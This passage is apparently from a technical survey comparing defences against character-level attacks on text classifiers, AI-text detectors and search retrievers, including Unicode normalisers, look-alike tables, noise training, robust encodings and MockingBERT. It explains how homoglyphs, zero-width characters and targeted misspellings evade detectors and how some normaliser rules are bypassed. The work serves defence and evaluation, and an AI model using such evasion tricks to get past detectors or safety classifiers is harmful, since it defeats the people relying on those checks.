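The order of NFKC normalization and look-alike replacement occasionally matters, because the two can convert the same character differently. NFKC turns the old-fashioned long s (ſ) into an ordinary s, but a table based on appearance could turn it into an f. Paultendo's blog post *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters* compares NFKC with the Unicode Consortium's table of look-alikes and finds 31 conflicts.

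### Why a normaliser can restore the text exactly

Let $N$ be the normaliser, $x$ the original text and $x'$ the attacked version. Suppose $N$ leaves $x$ unchanged, deletes every character the attacker inserted and turns every substitute back into the letter it replaced. Then

$$N(x')=x,\qquad\text{so}\qquad f(N(x'))=f(x)$$

for any model $f$. Robust accuracy against these edits equals clean accuracy, even if the attacker changes every letter in the text. Robust encodings built from connected components give a similar guarantee, but they merge words with different meanings, such as "at" and "aunt". A normaliser for English mostly merges characters that an English reader would not tell apart anyway.

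No such rule exists for a dropped letter, because "mess", "mass" and "miss" can all become "mss".

In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, Shill and Nandi (2026) tested how completely a normaliser restores attacked text. They applied several attacks to 2,160 documents, then removed zero-width characters, replaced look-alikes using a table of 47, and ran NFKC. They measured each document's similarity to the original by comparing three-character sequences.

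| Attack | Similarity before | Similarity after | Documents restored exactly, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-width characters | 0.000 | 0.999 | 97 |
| Homoglyphs | 0.118 | 0.988 | 31 |
| Misspellings | 0.991 | 0.991 | 22 |

The other 3% of the zero-width documents differed only because NFKC also changed characters that were already in the original. The normaliser repaired no misspellings. The 22% in the last row are documents that contained nothing for the misspelling attack to change.

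The homoglyph result is low because the table is missing one entry. The attack replaces a capital I with either a Greek or a Cyrillic look-alike, and the table contains only the Greek one. A single leftover character keeps a document from counting as exactly restored, although it usually makes little difference to a model.

Shill and Nandi also ran nine detectors of AI-written text on the restored documents. Normalising returned all nine to their usual detection rates after a zero-width attack, and to between 86% and 104% of those rates after a homoglyph attack.

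Normalising also reduced how often human writing was mistaken for AI writing. One detector, which scores how predictable a text is to a language model, was set to flag 1% of unaltered human documents as AI-written. It flagged 98% of those documents when they contained zero-width characters, and 1% again after the text was normalised.

### Normalising compared with training on noise

*Antares-Smaug* tested both kinds of defence against the same twelve Unicode tricks, including soft hyphens, full-width letters, variation selectors and Greek look-alikes. The researchers wrote one normaliser knowing which tricks would be tested. They wrote another from a smaller set of examples, which contained Cyrillic look-alikes and zero-width spaces but none of the twelve tricks, and finalised its code before running the tests.

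The training defence added 761 texts containing typos, capital letters, Cyrillic look-alikes and zero-width spaces to Laya's 2,818 training examples. The result was compared with a control model trained on the same number of extra texts without this character noise.

| Defence | Correct answers lost without it, % | Correct answers lost with it, % | Change in clean accuracy, points |
|---|---|---|---|
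| Normaliser, attack list known | 34.9 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| Normaliser, attack list not used | 34.9 | 23.7 | 0.0 |
| Training on character noise | 34.7 | 31.0 | −0.7 |

The normaliser written with the attack list prevented nearly all the damage, but a real defender would not have that list. It is fairer to compare the other normaliser with the noise-trained model, since both started from the same examples of character noise. That normaliser reduced the accuracy loss by 11.2 points, and training reduced it by 3.7. Clean accuracy fell slightly after training, but this could be chance, as the 95% interval for the change runs from −3.0 to +1.6 points.

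The normaliser's 11.2-point improvement probably came entirely from tricks its rules already covered. Three of the twelve tricks appear to use zero-width spaces or Cyrillic letters at different densities from the examples, and they reduced correct answers by 72%, 57% and 5.7%. Completely repairing only those three would reduce the average loss by the same 11.2 points. A rule written for Cyrillic letters works however many of them the attacker uses, but it doesn't handle Greek letters.

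The training defence also used only 761 noisy texts. The loss fell by only 5.8 points even on the kinds of noise in those texts, which suggests that there were too few of them to teach the model much.

### What larger-scale training adds

Mady and colleagues trained their detector of AI-written text on about 1.5 million examples. Over 500,000 came from RAID, a collection that includes texts altered by homoglyphs, zero-width spaces and other attacks. The next table shows its detection rates on attacked texts, again with 1% of human-written texts wrongly flagged. "Raw" texts did not pass through the normaliser.

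| Training text | Text in use | Homoglyphs, % caught | Zero-width spaces, % caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised | Raw | 11.05 | 1.12 |
| Raw | Raw | 85.78 | 73.80 |
| Raw | Normalised | 96.98 | 96.98 |

Training on many examples of the same attacks therefore gives substantial protection, far more than Laya gained from its 761 noisy texts. Normalising raised detection of both attacks the rest of the way to the rate for unattacked text.

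Normalising the training data removed this protection because it turned the attacked examples back into ordinary text, leaving the detector no examples of these attacks to learn from. Three of RAID's attacks only substitute homoglyphs, add zero-width spaces or change spacing, so their normalised versions were identical to the originals and were removed as duplicates. This reduced a sample of 1,892 RAID texts to 1,223, a loss of 35.4%.

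Across all of RAID's test texts, attacked and unattacked, the four combinations gave these detection rates:

| Training text | Raw text in use, % caught | Normalised text in use, % caught |
|---|---|---|
| Normalised | 79.48 | 94.52 |
| Raw | 93.78 | 96.57 |

The best combination beats normalising at both stages by only about two points, which is too little to trust because three training runs with the same settings differed by up to 10.68 points in a separate check. Normalising also left fewer training examples, which could explain part of the difference. The drop to 79.48% is much stronger evidence, especially since it fits the near-total failure on homoglyphs and zero-width spaces.

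Keeping the attacked examples may also give the model some protection against characters that get past the normaliser.

Normalising text when the model was in use did little harm to its performance on other text. It lowered detection by 0.09 to 0.24 points in nine of the twelve test categories and made no measurable difference on two other collections that contained no Unicode attacks.

A normaliser can also protect an existing model without retraining it. Mady and colleagues put theirs in front of Fast-DetectGPT, an AI-text detector that was not trained on labelled examples. They measured how often the detector ranked an AI-written text above a human-written one, where random guessing gives 0.5. Normalising the input raised this score from 0.604 to 0.875 under zero-width attacks and from 0.683 to 0.873 under homoglyph attacks.

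Results from a Polish safety classifier are further evidence that cleaning the input helps even a model trained on noise. Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, trained the classifier on text with typos, homoglyphs, altered accents and digits in place of letters. Cleaning the input before classification still raised its F1 score on attacked text by 6.9 points and cut the number of changed answers by two thirds.

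### How complete the look-alike table needs to be

How much a missing entry matters depends on the model that follows the normaliser. Adjei and Ayivor (2025), in *Semantic Superiority vs. Forensic Efficiency*, tested normaliser tables of different sizes in front of two fraud-email detectors. One detector used 35 hand-designed features, such as the number of financial words and the share of capital letters, and the other used word frequencies. The results table gives the share of altered fraud emails that each detector caught.

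| Look-alike table | Hand-designed features, % caught | Word frequencies, % caught |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | 50.72 | 98.55 |
| Small | 73.91 | 98.91 |
| Full | 93.12 | 98.91 |

The first detector missed about half the fraudulent emails without a table and a quarter with a small one, which is how an outdated table might perform. The second did almost as well without a table, possibly because a language model wrote the fraudulent emails, while the legitimate ones came from the energy company Enron in 2001 and 2002. The two sets probably differ in so many words that hiding a few makes little difference. The second detector's result may therefore not carry over to real fraud.

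A larger table can reverse more substitutions, but it can also do harm. Shill and Nandi replaced their 47-entry table with the 1,861 entries from the Unicode Consortium's list that map to basic Latin letters, digits or punctuation. On RAID, the share of substituted characters reversed rose only from 99.3% to 99.9%, because the short table already covered nearly all the characters in that attack. On a second collection, the share rose from 61.8% to 98.0%.

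But the longer list rewrote 15.3% of the unaltered RAID documents, compared with 2.8% for the short table. With the longer list, four of the nine detectors flagged more unaltered human texts as AI-written, while the short table caused no such increase. Detection after a homoglyph attack was no better overall, at 80% to 105% of its usual level.

The longer list does this damage because it is meant for comparing strings. *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (Unicode Consortium, 2025) describes how a program converts each string to a "skeleton", in which one character stands for a group of look-alikes. If two strings have the same skeleton, a reader might confuse them. A website can use this to block a new account called "pаypal", with a Cyrillic а, because it has the same skeleton as "paypal". The skeleton of "A1" is "Al", with a lowercase L. That is fine for a comparison, but it corrupts the text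 if a normaliser passes the skeleton to a model.

An operator also has to keep the look-alike table up to date. The Unicode Consortium guarantees that the normal forms of existing characters won't change in future versions, but it doesn't guarantee this for the look-alike data.

None of these studies tested an attacker who searches for characters that the normaliser misses. Such an attacker could use a look-alike that is not in the table, or avoid unusual characters. Charmer fooled classifiers with ordinary symbols, as in "%harming", and all four Unicode normal forms leave basic Latin text unchanged. If a look-alike is missing from the table, a corrector such as BERT-Defense may still guess the word correctly from context.

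For usernames and web addresses, the Unicode Consortium recommends allowing only characters from an approved list. This blocks any look-alike that is not on the list, even if no table of look-alikes includes it. The rule is too strict for ordinary messages, where people use many scripts and symbols.

### When the unusual characters belong in the text

Some writers need the characters that a normaliser removes. In Persian, a zero-width character distinguishes the word for "a letter" from the word for "names", so deleting it changes the meaning. The usual spelling of "Sri Lanka" in Sinhala also contains a zero-width character, and without it the first part of the name looks wrong.

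Compatibility normalisation can change meaning. It turns a superscript into an ordinary digit, so "2⁵" becomes "25". The Unicode Consortium warns that the compatibility forms, NFKC and NFKD, "must not be blindly applied to arbitrary text". Dropping accents, as Mady and colleagues do, causes similar problems in languages where an accent distinguishes one word from another. They tested only English and do not claim that their results hold for other scripts.

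Look-alike tables are riskiest when a system handles several scripts. A table that turns every Cyrillic а into a Latin a would corrupt ordinary Russian text. The normaliser that *Antares-Smaug* specified in advance replaces Cyrillic letters only in words that also contain Latin ones, so it would repair "pаypal" but leave a Russian sentence unchanged.

An attacker can get around that rule by writing a whole word in look-alikes. The Unicode Consortium gives the example of "scope", which can be spelled entirely in Cyrillic letters, leaving no mixture of scripts to trigger the replacement. A stricter rule could flag every word that has a look-alike in another script, but the Consortium warns that this would flag many legitimate Latin and Cyrillic words. A system that knows which language to expect can make better decisions. In an English sentence, "scope" in Cyrillic letters is almost certainly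 a disguise, but a Russian name in Cyrillic letters may be legitimate.

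## How much clean accuracy does each defence cost, and can a combination avoid it?

A Unicode normaliser barely lowers accuracy on ordinary English text. Defences against misspelled words usually lower clean accuracy, and since most messages contain no attack, a small loss can outweigh the benefit.

### The losses side by side

Three studies measured how much defences reduce BERT's clean accuracy. Pruthi and colleagues used movie reviews and 200 sentence pairs from a paraphrase test, Jones and colleagues averaged results over six GLUE tasks, and Abad Rocamora and colleagues used movie reviews in their study of the Charmer attack. The table gives accuracy on unaltered text in per cent.

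| Defence | Movie reviews, 2019 | Paraphrases, 2019 | Six tasks, 2020 | Movie reviews, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3 | 89.0 | 86.2 | 92.43 |
| Noise augmentation | 90.2 | – | 83.1 | – |
| Adversarial training | 89.6 | – | – | 87.20 |
| After the Deadline (spell checker) | 89.0 | 89.9 | – | – |
| Recogniser, pass-through | 89.8 | 89.0 | – | – |
| Recogniser, background model | 89.3 | – | – | – |
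| Recogniser, neutral word | 88.3 | 84.0 | 78.2 | – |
| Recogniser, "strongest" version | – | – | – | 88.53 |
| Agglomerative encodings | – | – | 76.1 | 83.94 |

Noise augmentation reduced clean accuracy the least, and robust encodings reduced it the most. In the 2024 study, BERT classified 34 fewer of the 872 reviews correctly when the recogniser processed its input first, and 74 fewer with the encodings.

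Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 0.7 points in 2019 and 5.2 in 2024. The 2019 loss was smaller partly because the training changed the model so little. It raised accuracy under one edit by only 1.2 points, while the 2024 version more than doubled it. Some of the 5.2-point loss may also reflect shorter training, since the adversarially trained models were trained for only one pass through the data and the undefended model appears to be ready-made. The recogniser's 1.3-point lead over adversarial training is too small to trust, because the five trained models had a standard deviation of 1.34 points.

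Training against character edits lowered clean accuracy less than training against word replacements, which left it at 80.94%. Abad Rocamora and colleagues conclude that robustness to character edits conflicts less with clean accuracy than robustness to word replacements does.

### Where the losses come from

The averages hide large differences between tasks. The next table shows how many percentage points of clean accuracy each defence lost in experiments by Jones and colleagues.

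| Defence | SST-2 | MRPC | QQP | MNLI | QNLI | RTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise augmentation | 1.6 | 3.4 | 2.6 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 7.6 |
| Recogniser, neutral word | 4.2 | 6.8 | 3.7 | 8.7 | 8.1 | 16.2 |
| Agglomerative encodings | 10.7 | 3.9 | 6.3 | 15.5 | 12.0 | 11.9 |

A recogniser loses accuracy when it "corrects" words that were already right. In an example from *FiRo* (Nguyen and Chen, 2023), the recogniser replaced "Alex", "Trebek", "Jeopardy" and "recovering" with unknown-word markers in a news sentence about Jeopardy! host Alex Trebek recovering from a minor heart attack. Its 10,000-word vocabulary was too small to include many names, and the same weakness caused the five-point loss on paraphrases in the table above.

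The recogniser's vocabulary may also explain why it lost more accuracy than the encodings on MRPC and RTE. Jones and colleagues trained a separate recogniser on each task's text, and these two tasks have the least text. The encodings use the same 100,000 words for every task.

Robust encodings lose accuracy by merging words. In the sentence about Trebek, they turned "host" into "heart", "minor" into "mother" and "Los" into "less".

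An encoding that has to handle more typos merges more words. Connected-component encodings built to handle one inner edit per word lowered average clean accuracy by 13.5 points, to 72.7%. Those built to handle only reordered inner letters lowered it by 4.8 points, to 81.4%, with a loss of 0.6 points on SST-2. A defender who can rule out some kinds of edit therefore loses less clean accuracy.

Noise training leaves the input unchanged, but the model has to learn to handle misspellings as well as the task. Náplava, Popel and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Model Robustness to User-generated Noisy Texts*, suggest that learning both at once does most harm when there are few training examples. A larger model with plenty of data can do both. The noise augmentation losses in the table broadly fit this explanation, since RTE and MRPC have the fewest examples and had the largest losses.

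A translation experiment by Náplava and colleagues fits it too. They trained a large Czech-to-English system on a mixture of original and noisy text without increasing the number of training steps. They tested it on 2,223 sentences that people had typed into a translation website and annotators had corrected. BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale of 0 to 100, was 50.9 for the system trained on clean text, 50.5 for the noise-trained one, and 50.4 for the clean-trained system with a grammar corrector in front of it. Neither defence lowered BLEU by more than half a point.

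The amount of noise in training also affects how much clean accuracy a model loses. *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks* (2026) varied the share of altered training examples from none to all. With 70% altered, CodeLlama-7B lost about a fifth less performance on altered prompts than after ordinary training, and its success rate on clean prompts fell only slightly. Too much noise harmed performance on the task itself, which the paper attributes to the model giving noisy patterns too much weight.

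Finally, some tasks depend on exact words. A movie review usually contains several clues to its sentiment, so a classifier can do without one. The encodings lost 15.5 points on MNLI, where changing one word can change whether two statements agree. Nguyen and Chen also tested named-entity recognition (finding the names of people, places and organisations in a text). The encodings and a recogniser that replaced unknown words did poorly because they removed or changed the names. Nguyen and Chen expect similar problems in translation and summarisation.

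### Choosing how much accuracy to give up

Agglomerative clustering lets a designer adjust the trade-off through the weight $\gamma$, which is 0 for connected components. Jones and colleagues chose 0.3 because it gave the highest robust accuracy on held-out movie reviews.

| Test | $\gamma$ | Clean accuracy, % | Robust accuracy, % | Gap, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0 | 80.6 | 80.1 | 0.5 |
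| SST-2 | 0.3 | 83.1 | 80.7 | 2.4 |
| Average of six tasks | 0 | 72.7 | 70.0 | 2.7 |
| Average of six tasks | 0.3 | 76.1 | 71.3 | 4.8 |

On the six tasks, raising $\gamma$ from 0 to 0.3 improved clean accuracy by 3.4 points and robust accuracy by 1.3, so the gap between them widened by 2.1. On SST-2, clean accuracy kept rising as $\gamma$ increased further, even after robust accuracy began to fall. A designer who expects few attacks might therefore choose a value above 0.3.

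How much clean accuracy is worth giving up depends on how common attacks are. If a share $q$ of the messages are attacked, overall accuracy is

$$A(q)=(1-q)\,A_{\text{clean}}+q\,A_{\text{attack}} .$$

In the six-task study, undefended BERT averaged 86.2% on clean text and 6.6% under attack, while the agglomerative encodings averaged 76.1% on clean text, with a robust accuracy of 71.3%. Their overall accuracy is equal when the share of attacked messages, $q$, is about 0.135, so the encodings do better only if attackers alter more than about one message in seven. On these figures, neither the recogniser (78.2% clean, 35.3% under attack) nor noise augmentation (83.1% and 12.2%) is the best choice at any $q$.

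This calculation counts every error equally and assumes that attackers make only inner-letter edits. The unconstrained Charmer attack succeeded against the encodings every time, so against that attack they would reduce clean accuracy without providing any protection.

### Noise training in a new tokenizer

A combination might keep more clean accuracy by training only a small component in front of the main model on noise. *MockingBERT* (Jezabek and Singh, 2022) does this by replacing BERT's tokenizer and embedding table with a neural network that reads characters. The rest of BERT, including any task-specific training it has already had, stays unchanged.

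The network uses three bidirectional LSTM layers. At every character, it predicts whether a token ends there and what embedding that token should have. BERT receives only the embeddings at the predicted token ends.

To train the network, a program runs BERT's ordinary tokenizer on a correctly spelled sentence and records where the tokens end and what their embeddings are. It then often misspells the sentence by inserting, deleting or swapping characters, splitting long words or joining neighbouring ones. The network has to reproduce the original tokens from the altered text. If $b_t$ is 1 at a true token end and 0 elsewhere, and $e_t$ is the correct embedding there, the loss has the form

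$$L=\sum_t(b_t-\hat b_t)^2+\lambda\sum_{t:\,b_t=1}\lVert e_t-\hat e_t\rVert^2 ,$$

where $\hat b_t$ and $\hat e_t$ are the network's predictions and $\lambda$ keeps the two parts at a similar size. Given "beuatiful", the network should mark a single token ending at the l and produce an embedding close to that of "beautiful".

LEAF also trains a model to give misspelled text the same representation as the clean text. Neither method needs labelled examples, and one MockingBERT network can serve several tasks. MockingBERT also doesn't need to produce a single correction. For "stupd", it could produce an embedding between those of "stupid" and "stud", and the rest of BERT could then use the context to interpret it. However, it produces no corrected text for a moderator to inspect.

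Jezabek and Singh tested it with WordScoreAttack, which first looks for words that are much more common in one class than in the other. For a positive and a negative class, a word's score is

$$\text{score}(w)=\log\frac{(n_+(w)+1)/(N_++V)}{(n_-(w)+1)/(N_-+V)} ,$$

where $n_+(w)$ and $n_-(w)$ count how often the word appears in each class, $N_+$ and $N_-$ are the total numbers of words, and $V$ is the vocabulary size. The attack misspells the highest-scoring words for the predicted class, trying up to four edits on each of up to ten words. It keeps first and last letters in place, and one version can also add or remove spaces.

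The table gives accuracy in per cent on 500 film reviews from IMDb. Augmented BERT is BERT trained in the usual way on text with the same kinds of misspelling.

| System | Clean | Under attack | Under attack, spaces included |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 88.0 | 60.6 | 58.6 |
| Augmented BERT | 88.4 | 53.6 | 55.4 |
| Agglomerative encodings | 78.6 | 72.0 | 53.8 |
| MockingBERT | 86.8 | 70.6 | 69.0 |
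| MockingBERT, no spacing errors in training | 87.2 | 74.4 | 60.2 |
| MockingBERT, no misspellings in training | 86.4 | 56.4 | 53.6 |

MockingBERT lost 1.2 points of accuracy on clean text, or six reviews, while the encodings lost 9.4. The two were about equally robust when the attack could not edit spaces. When it could, MockingBERT led by 15 points, and the encodings did worse than undefended BERT. Without space edits, the encodings would give better overall accuracy than MockingBERT only if more than about 85% of the reviews were attacked.

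The gain depends on both the new network and the noise. When trained without misspellings, MockingBERT was less robust than BERT, and BERT itself became less robust with ordinary noise augmentation. This supports the explanation by Pruthi and colleagues that a model learns more about misspellings from a correct answer for every word than from one label for a whole text.

Training on spacing errors improved accuracy by 8.8 points under the attack that edits spaces but lowered it by 3.8 points under the other attack.

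### Where MockingBERT falls behind

The encodings were clearly better on short reviews when the attacker could not edit spaces. SST-2 and SST-5 contain single sentences from movie reviews, with two and five possible labels respectively. The Yelp datasets contain longer reviews of businesses. Each cell gives clean accuracy, accuracy under attack, and accuracy when the attacker can also edit spaces.

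| Dataset | BERT | Agglomerative encodings | MockingBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 91.4 / 42.2 / 38.8 | 75.8 / 72.6 / 33.8 | 86.2 / 57.0 / 56.8 |
| SST-5 | 56.2 / 5.8 / 5.0 | 41.0 / 34.6 / 6.0 | 51.6 / 10.8 / 13.2 |
| Yelp, 2 labels | 95.2 / 71.2 / 70.4 | 90.4 / 86.4 / 71.0 | 95.2 / 88.6 / 89.8 |
| Yelp, 5 labels | 61.8 / 27.2 / 25.0 | 52.4 / 42.6 / 26.0 | 60.0 / 40.8 / 41.0 |

On SST-2, the encodings led by 15.6 points under the attack without space edits. Ten misspellings can alter nearly every informative word in a single sentence, so small errors in MockingBERT's embeddings add up. Most inner-letter typos don't change an encoding, however many words contain one. In longer reviews, MockingBERT receives many words the attacker has not changed.

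MockingBERT's largest loss of clean accuracy was also on SST. Jezabek and Singh report changes ranging from a gain of 0.2 points to a loss of 4.6, compared with losses of 4.8 to 17.4 for the encodings. But these ranges use the better of two versions of each defence on each dataset. One version of MockingBERT, the one in the tables here, copied the embeddings of the original BERT, and the other copied those of a BERT already trained for the task. The second version lost 7.2 points on SST-5, so a user who has to choose a version in advance could lose more than 4.6 points.

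The results were similar with RoBERTa in place of BERT. On IMDb, clean accuracy fell from 90.8% to 87.2%, while accuracy under the attack with spaces rose from 69.6% to 77.0%. The encodings had 60.8% accuracy under the same attack.

WordScoreAttack is much weaker than Charmer. In these tests it makes at most 40 attempts per review, and it chooses words by their frequency in each class rather than by their effect on the model it is attacking. When Jezabek and Singh let it alter 40 words instead of ten, undefended BERT's accuracy on IMDb fell from about 60% to 26.6%. MockingBERT's scores are therefore upper limits on its robust accuracy, and a more thorough search could lower them considerably.

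### Training the classifier on a corrector's output

A classifier can also learn to work with a front end's mistakes if it trains on that front end's output. Robust encodings require this training, but it is optional with a corrector, and Nguyen and Chen tested whether it helps there.

Their corrector, FiRo, tries to avoid both false corrections and merged words. It represents each word much as the semi-character recogniser does, then mixes in the words on either side:

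$$c_i=\alpha h_i+\tfrac{1-\alpha}{2}\,(h_{i-1}+h_{i+1}) .$$

Here $h_i$ represents the word at position $i$, and training sets $\alpha$. Because the context reaches only one word in each direction, a typo can affect at most three of the corrector's outputs. FiRo then chooses the most probable word within one edit of the typed string, usually from fewer than 100 candidates, so it can use a 100,000-word vocabulary without choosing among all the words each time.

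Nguyen and Chen measured fidelity, the share of output words that match the original, on clean sentences and on copies with up to ten random typos. They also measured robustness, which is roughly 1 minus the sensitivity defined earlier.

| Front end | Fidelity | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Agglomerative encodings | 0.678 | 0.931 |
| Recogniser, unknown-word marker | 0.863 | 0.811 |
| FiRo | 0.910 | 0.962 |

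The fidelity score is somewhat unfair to the encodings, since a classifier can learn from a code that isn't the original word. The robustness score is also limited because it comes from random typos rather than a search for harmful ones.

In attacks on the whole system, FiRo did better than the encodings on the six GLUE tasks when the attacker could alter only a few words. If BERT had trained on ordinary text before being paired with FiRo, the encodings did better once the attacker could alter more than five words. If BERT had trained on FiRo's output, they did better beyond three. FiRo did better than adversarial training and both versions of the recogniser throughout.

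Training BERT on FiRo's output instead of ordinary text made little difference. A corrector that preserves most of the text leaves the classifier little to adapt to, so an operator could add or update FiRo without retraining the classifier. But FiRo still makes many false corrections on real text. Its precision was 0.514 on sentences with typos from software projects, so nearly half of its changes were wrong. Precision was 0.306 for the pass-through recogniser and 0.076 for the one that replaced unknown words with a marker.

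### Changing only what looks wrong

A front end could avoid most false corrections by changing only words that are likely to be wrong. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* tested this with its dictionary corrector. A detector flagged words that were rare, unexpected in context or split into many fragments by the tokenizer, and a cautious version of the corrector left a flagged word unchanged if it had no confident replacement.

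The detector worked fairly well, with an F1 score of 0.77 to 0.81, and the defence did not damage clean prompts. But the corrector chose too many wrong words to improve accuracy on misspelled prompts. The paper argues that a fluent wrong word can do more harm than a visible typo, because nothing marks the word as suspect.

Letting a language model rewrite the whole prompt was much riskier. When Llama-3.1-8B corrected misspelled prompts for itself, its accuracy on yes-or-no questions about a passage fell from 73% to 13%, because it rewrote details that the questions depended on.

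Detecting typos may be more useful for deciding which prompts need extra processing. *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* found a signal inside language models that indicates typos in the input. Its method uses this signal to send only affected prompts through typo-aware reasoning, which recovered much of the lost accuracy and saved computation on clean prompts.

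A system can also use different defences for different types of edit. *Data-Driven Mitigation of Adversarial Text Perturbation* (2022) sorted common alterations into ten types and used two string rules to undo five of them. For the other five, it trained word embeddings that reflect spelling as well as meaning, so that the classifier can tolerate a misspelling without a corrector guessing the word. Mady and colleagues similarly combined fixed rules with training on attacked text. They normalised text only when the detector was in use, so that the training examples kept their attacks.

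## Which helps more with accidental misspellings, in search and in large language models?

In search, training the model on misspelled queries recovers about half of the performance lost to typos, with no measurable loss on correctly spelled queries. For large language models, letting the model reason before it answers has helped more than correcting the prompt first. There is much less evidence on whether fine-tuning helps language models handle typos better.

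### How accidents differ from attacks

An attacker looks for the most harmful edit, while a hurried typist makes mistakes by accident. Suppose, as in the earlier example of adversarial training, that only one of a sentence's hundred possible typos misleads the model. An attacker who finds that typo succeeds every time, but people who are equally likely to make any of the hundred would trigger the error only 1% of the time.

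The right measure for accidental typos is therefore an average, whereas robust accuracy takes the worst case. If $r(x'\mid x)$ is the probability that a person who means to type $x$ actually types $x'$, the measure is

$$\frac1n\sum_i\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim r(\cdot\mid x_i)}\,\mathbf{1}[f(x')=y_i].$$

Noise augmentation also works with an average, so it suits accidents better than attacks, provided the program's typos resemble people's.

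People's typos follow patterns, and *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a typo generator based on the keyboard layouts of twelve languages. It replaces a letter only with one from a neighbouring key, and swaps two letters only if different hands type them. Longer words get more typos, in proportion to the square root of their length, and most typos fall in the middle or at the end of a word. Human judges rated an average of 10 out of 15 English sentences with these typos as natural, compared with 4.8 out of 15 with random typos.

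The type of typo affects a test's results as well as its realism. Zhao and colleagues gave a small Gemma model maths problems in four languages, with typos in 40% of the words. It solved 26.0% with random typos, 36.2% with changes taken from Wikipedia's edit history and 42.7% with keyboard-based typos. Random typos therefore exaggerate the harm from ordinary typing. Keyboard-based typos may understate it, although some of the Wikipedia edits also changed a word's meaning, which may have lowered that score.

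A keyboard model also misses some misspellings, such as those by someone who thinks "committee" has one m. Sperduti and Moreo write that linguists call these errors, which come from a lack of knowledge, and distinguish them from mistakes, which come from tiredness or carelessness.

Finally, much of the input contains no misspelling at all, so clean accuracy matters here too.

### Typo-aware training for search

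Many search systems use a dense retriever, a model that turns the query and every stored passage into embeddings and returns the passages whose embeddings are closest to the query's. In *Dealing with Typos for BERT-based Passage Retrieval and Ranking*, Zhuang and Zuccon (2021) tested how well a BERT-based retriever handles typos by putting one random typo into each of 6,980 test queries from MS MARCO, a collection of 8.8 million passages with real search queries.

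Their typo-aware training is a simple form of noise augmentation. Each time a query comes up in training, the program has a 50% chance of adding a typo to it. The passage the retriever should find stays the same.

The scores below are mean reciprocal ranks. A query scores 1 if the first relevant passage is at the top of the results, 1/2 if it is second, 1/3 if third, and 0 if it is not in the top ten. BM25 is an older method that matches keywords. A re-ranker is a slower model that reads the query and each retrieved passage together and reorders the list.

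| System | Correct queries | Misspelled queries | Loss, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | .187 | .120 | 35.8 |
| Retriever, ordinary training | .296 | .141 | 52.3 |
| Retriever, typo-aware training | .300 | .219 | 27.0 |
| Re-ranker, ordinary training | .379 | .250 | 34.0 |
| Re-ranker, typo-aware training | .374 | .289 | 22.7 |

One typo halved the ordinary retriever's score and left it barely ahead of keyword matching. Typo-aware training recovered about half of the loss. It did not clearly worsen results on correctly spelled queries, where the small differences were not statistically significant.

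The training also helped with at least one real typo. For the query "sydeny climate", the ordinary retriever did not place the relevant passage in the top 1,000, while the typo-aware one ranked it 127th. That is a large improvement, but a person who reads only the first page of results still would not see the passage. A corrector that changed "sydeny" to "sydney" would have given the retriever the query the user meant.

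### Teaching the retriever to ignore the typo

Zhuang and Zuccon (2022), in *CharacterBERT and Self-Teaching for Improving the Robustness of Dense Retrievers*, traced the problem to how BERT's tokenizer splits misspelled words. In about 77% of their test queries, one typo changed two or three tokens, and the average query has only seven tokens.

They replaced BERT with CharacterBERT, which builds each word's embedding from its characters instead of from subwords. They also used a training method called self-teaching. For each query, the retriever's similarity scores give every candidate passage a probability. Self-teaching penalises the retriever when a misspelled query leads to different probabilities from the correctly spelled one. If "information technology" gives one passage 70% and another 20%, "infromation technology" should give them the same probabilities.

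The penalty resembles the one in TRADES, but uses random typos instead of the most harmful ones. CharacterBERT with self-teaching did significantly better on misspelled queries than BERT with the 2021 training.

Artificial typos could favour a model trained on the same kinds, so Zhuang and Zuccon also built a test set from typos people made in real searches. It contains 60 misspelled queries from a large search engine's log, each paired with its corrected version, and people judged which passages were relevant. Sixty queries are too few to detect small differences between systems.

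Later papers built on this training. *Typo-Robust Representation Learning for Dense Retrieval* (2023) compared a new method with the 2021 and 2022 methods, retraining retrievers with the older methods under the same settings. In *Typos-aware Bottlenecked Pre-Training for Robust Dense Retrieval*, Zhuang, Shou and colleagues (2023) moved typo-awareness to a stage of training before the model learns to search. They note that misspelled queries make up a significant part of commercial search engine traffic.

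Most test typos in this research are still artificial. *Analysing the Robustness of Dual Encoders for Dense Retrieval Against Misspellings* (2022) explains that no large set of naturally misspelled questions existed. Its program therefore created typos using random edits, substitutions of neighbouring keys, and a dictionary of common misspellings such as "comittee".

### Would a spelling corrector do better?

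The 2021 experiment had no spelling corrector, so it shows how much training helps but not whether training works better than correcting the input. Earlier work on dense retrievers had overlooked spelling correctors, so Zhuang and Zuccon added a comparison with leading ones in 2022. They present the comparison as a way to identify the advantages and limitations of training.

The 2021 scores do show how good a corrector would have to be. Suppose it fully repairs a share $c$ of the misspelled queries and leaves the rest as they were. The ordinary retriever behind it would then score about

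$$.141+c\,(.296-.141)$$

on misspelled queries. This equals the typo-aware retriever's .219 when $c$ is 0.5. A corrector that repairs more than half of the queries would therefore win on misspelled queries, if the ones it repairs are typical.

False corrections can cancel that advantage. Suppose 10% of queries contain a typo and the corrector repairs 80% of those, but it also changes some correct queries, and each of these changes does as much harm as a typo. The corrector does worse than typo-aware training once it damages more than about 3% of the correct queries. Search queries are short and full of names and product codes, so a general-purpose corrector could easily exceed that rate.

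The two defences can also share one model. In *Typos Correction Training against Misspellings from Text-to-Text Transformers*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues train the retriever to correct typos as part of learning to search. They argue that this removes the need for a separate spell checker. It would also remove the extra step before each search and the risk of a false correction overwriting the query.

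The same question came up earlier in machine translation. According to Sperduti and Moreo, a 2018 study by Belinkov and Bisk helped revive research on misspellings by showing how much they harm translation systems. The study's "natural" errors were real misspellings that a program took from lists and inserted into correct sentences. In the later Czech-to-English experiment by Náplava and colleagues, a corrector and noise training reduced translation quality on clean text by almost the same amount.

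### How much typos cost language models

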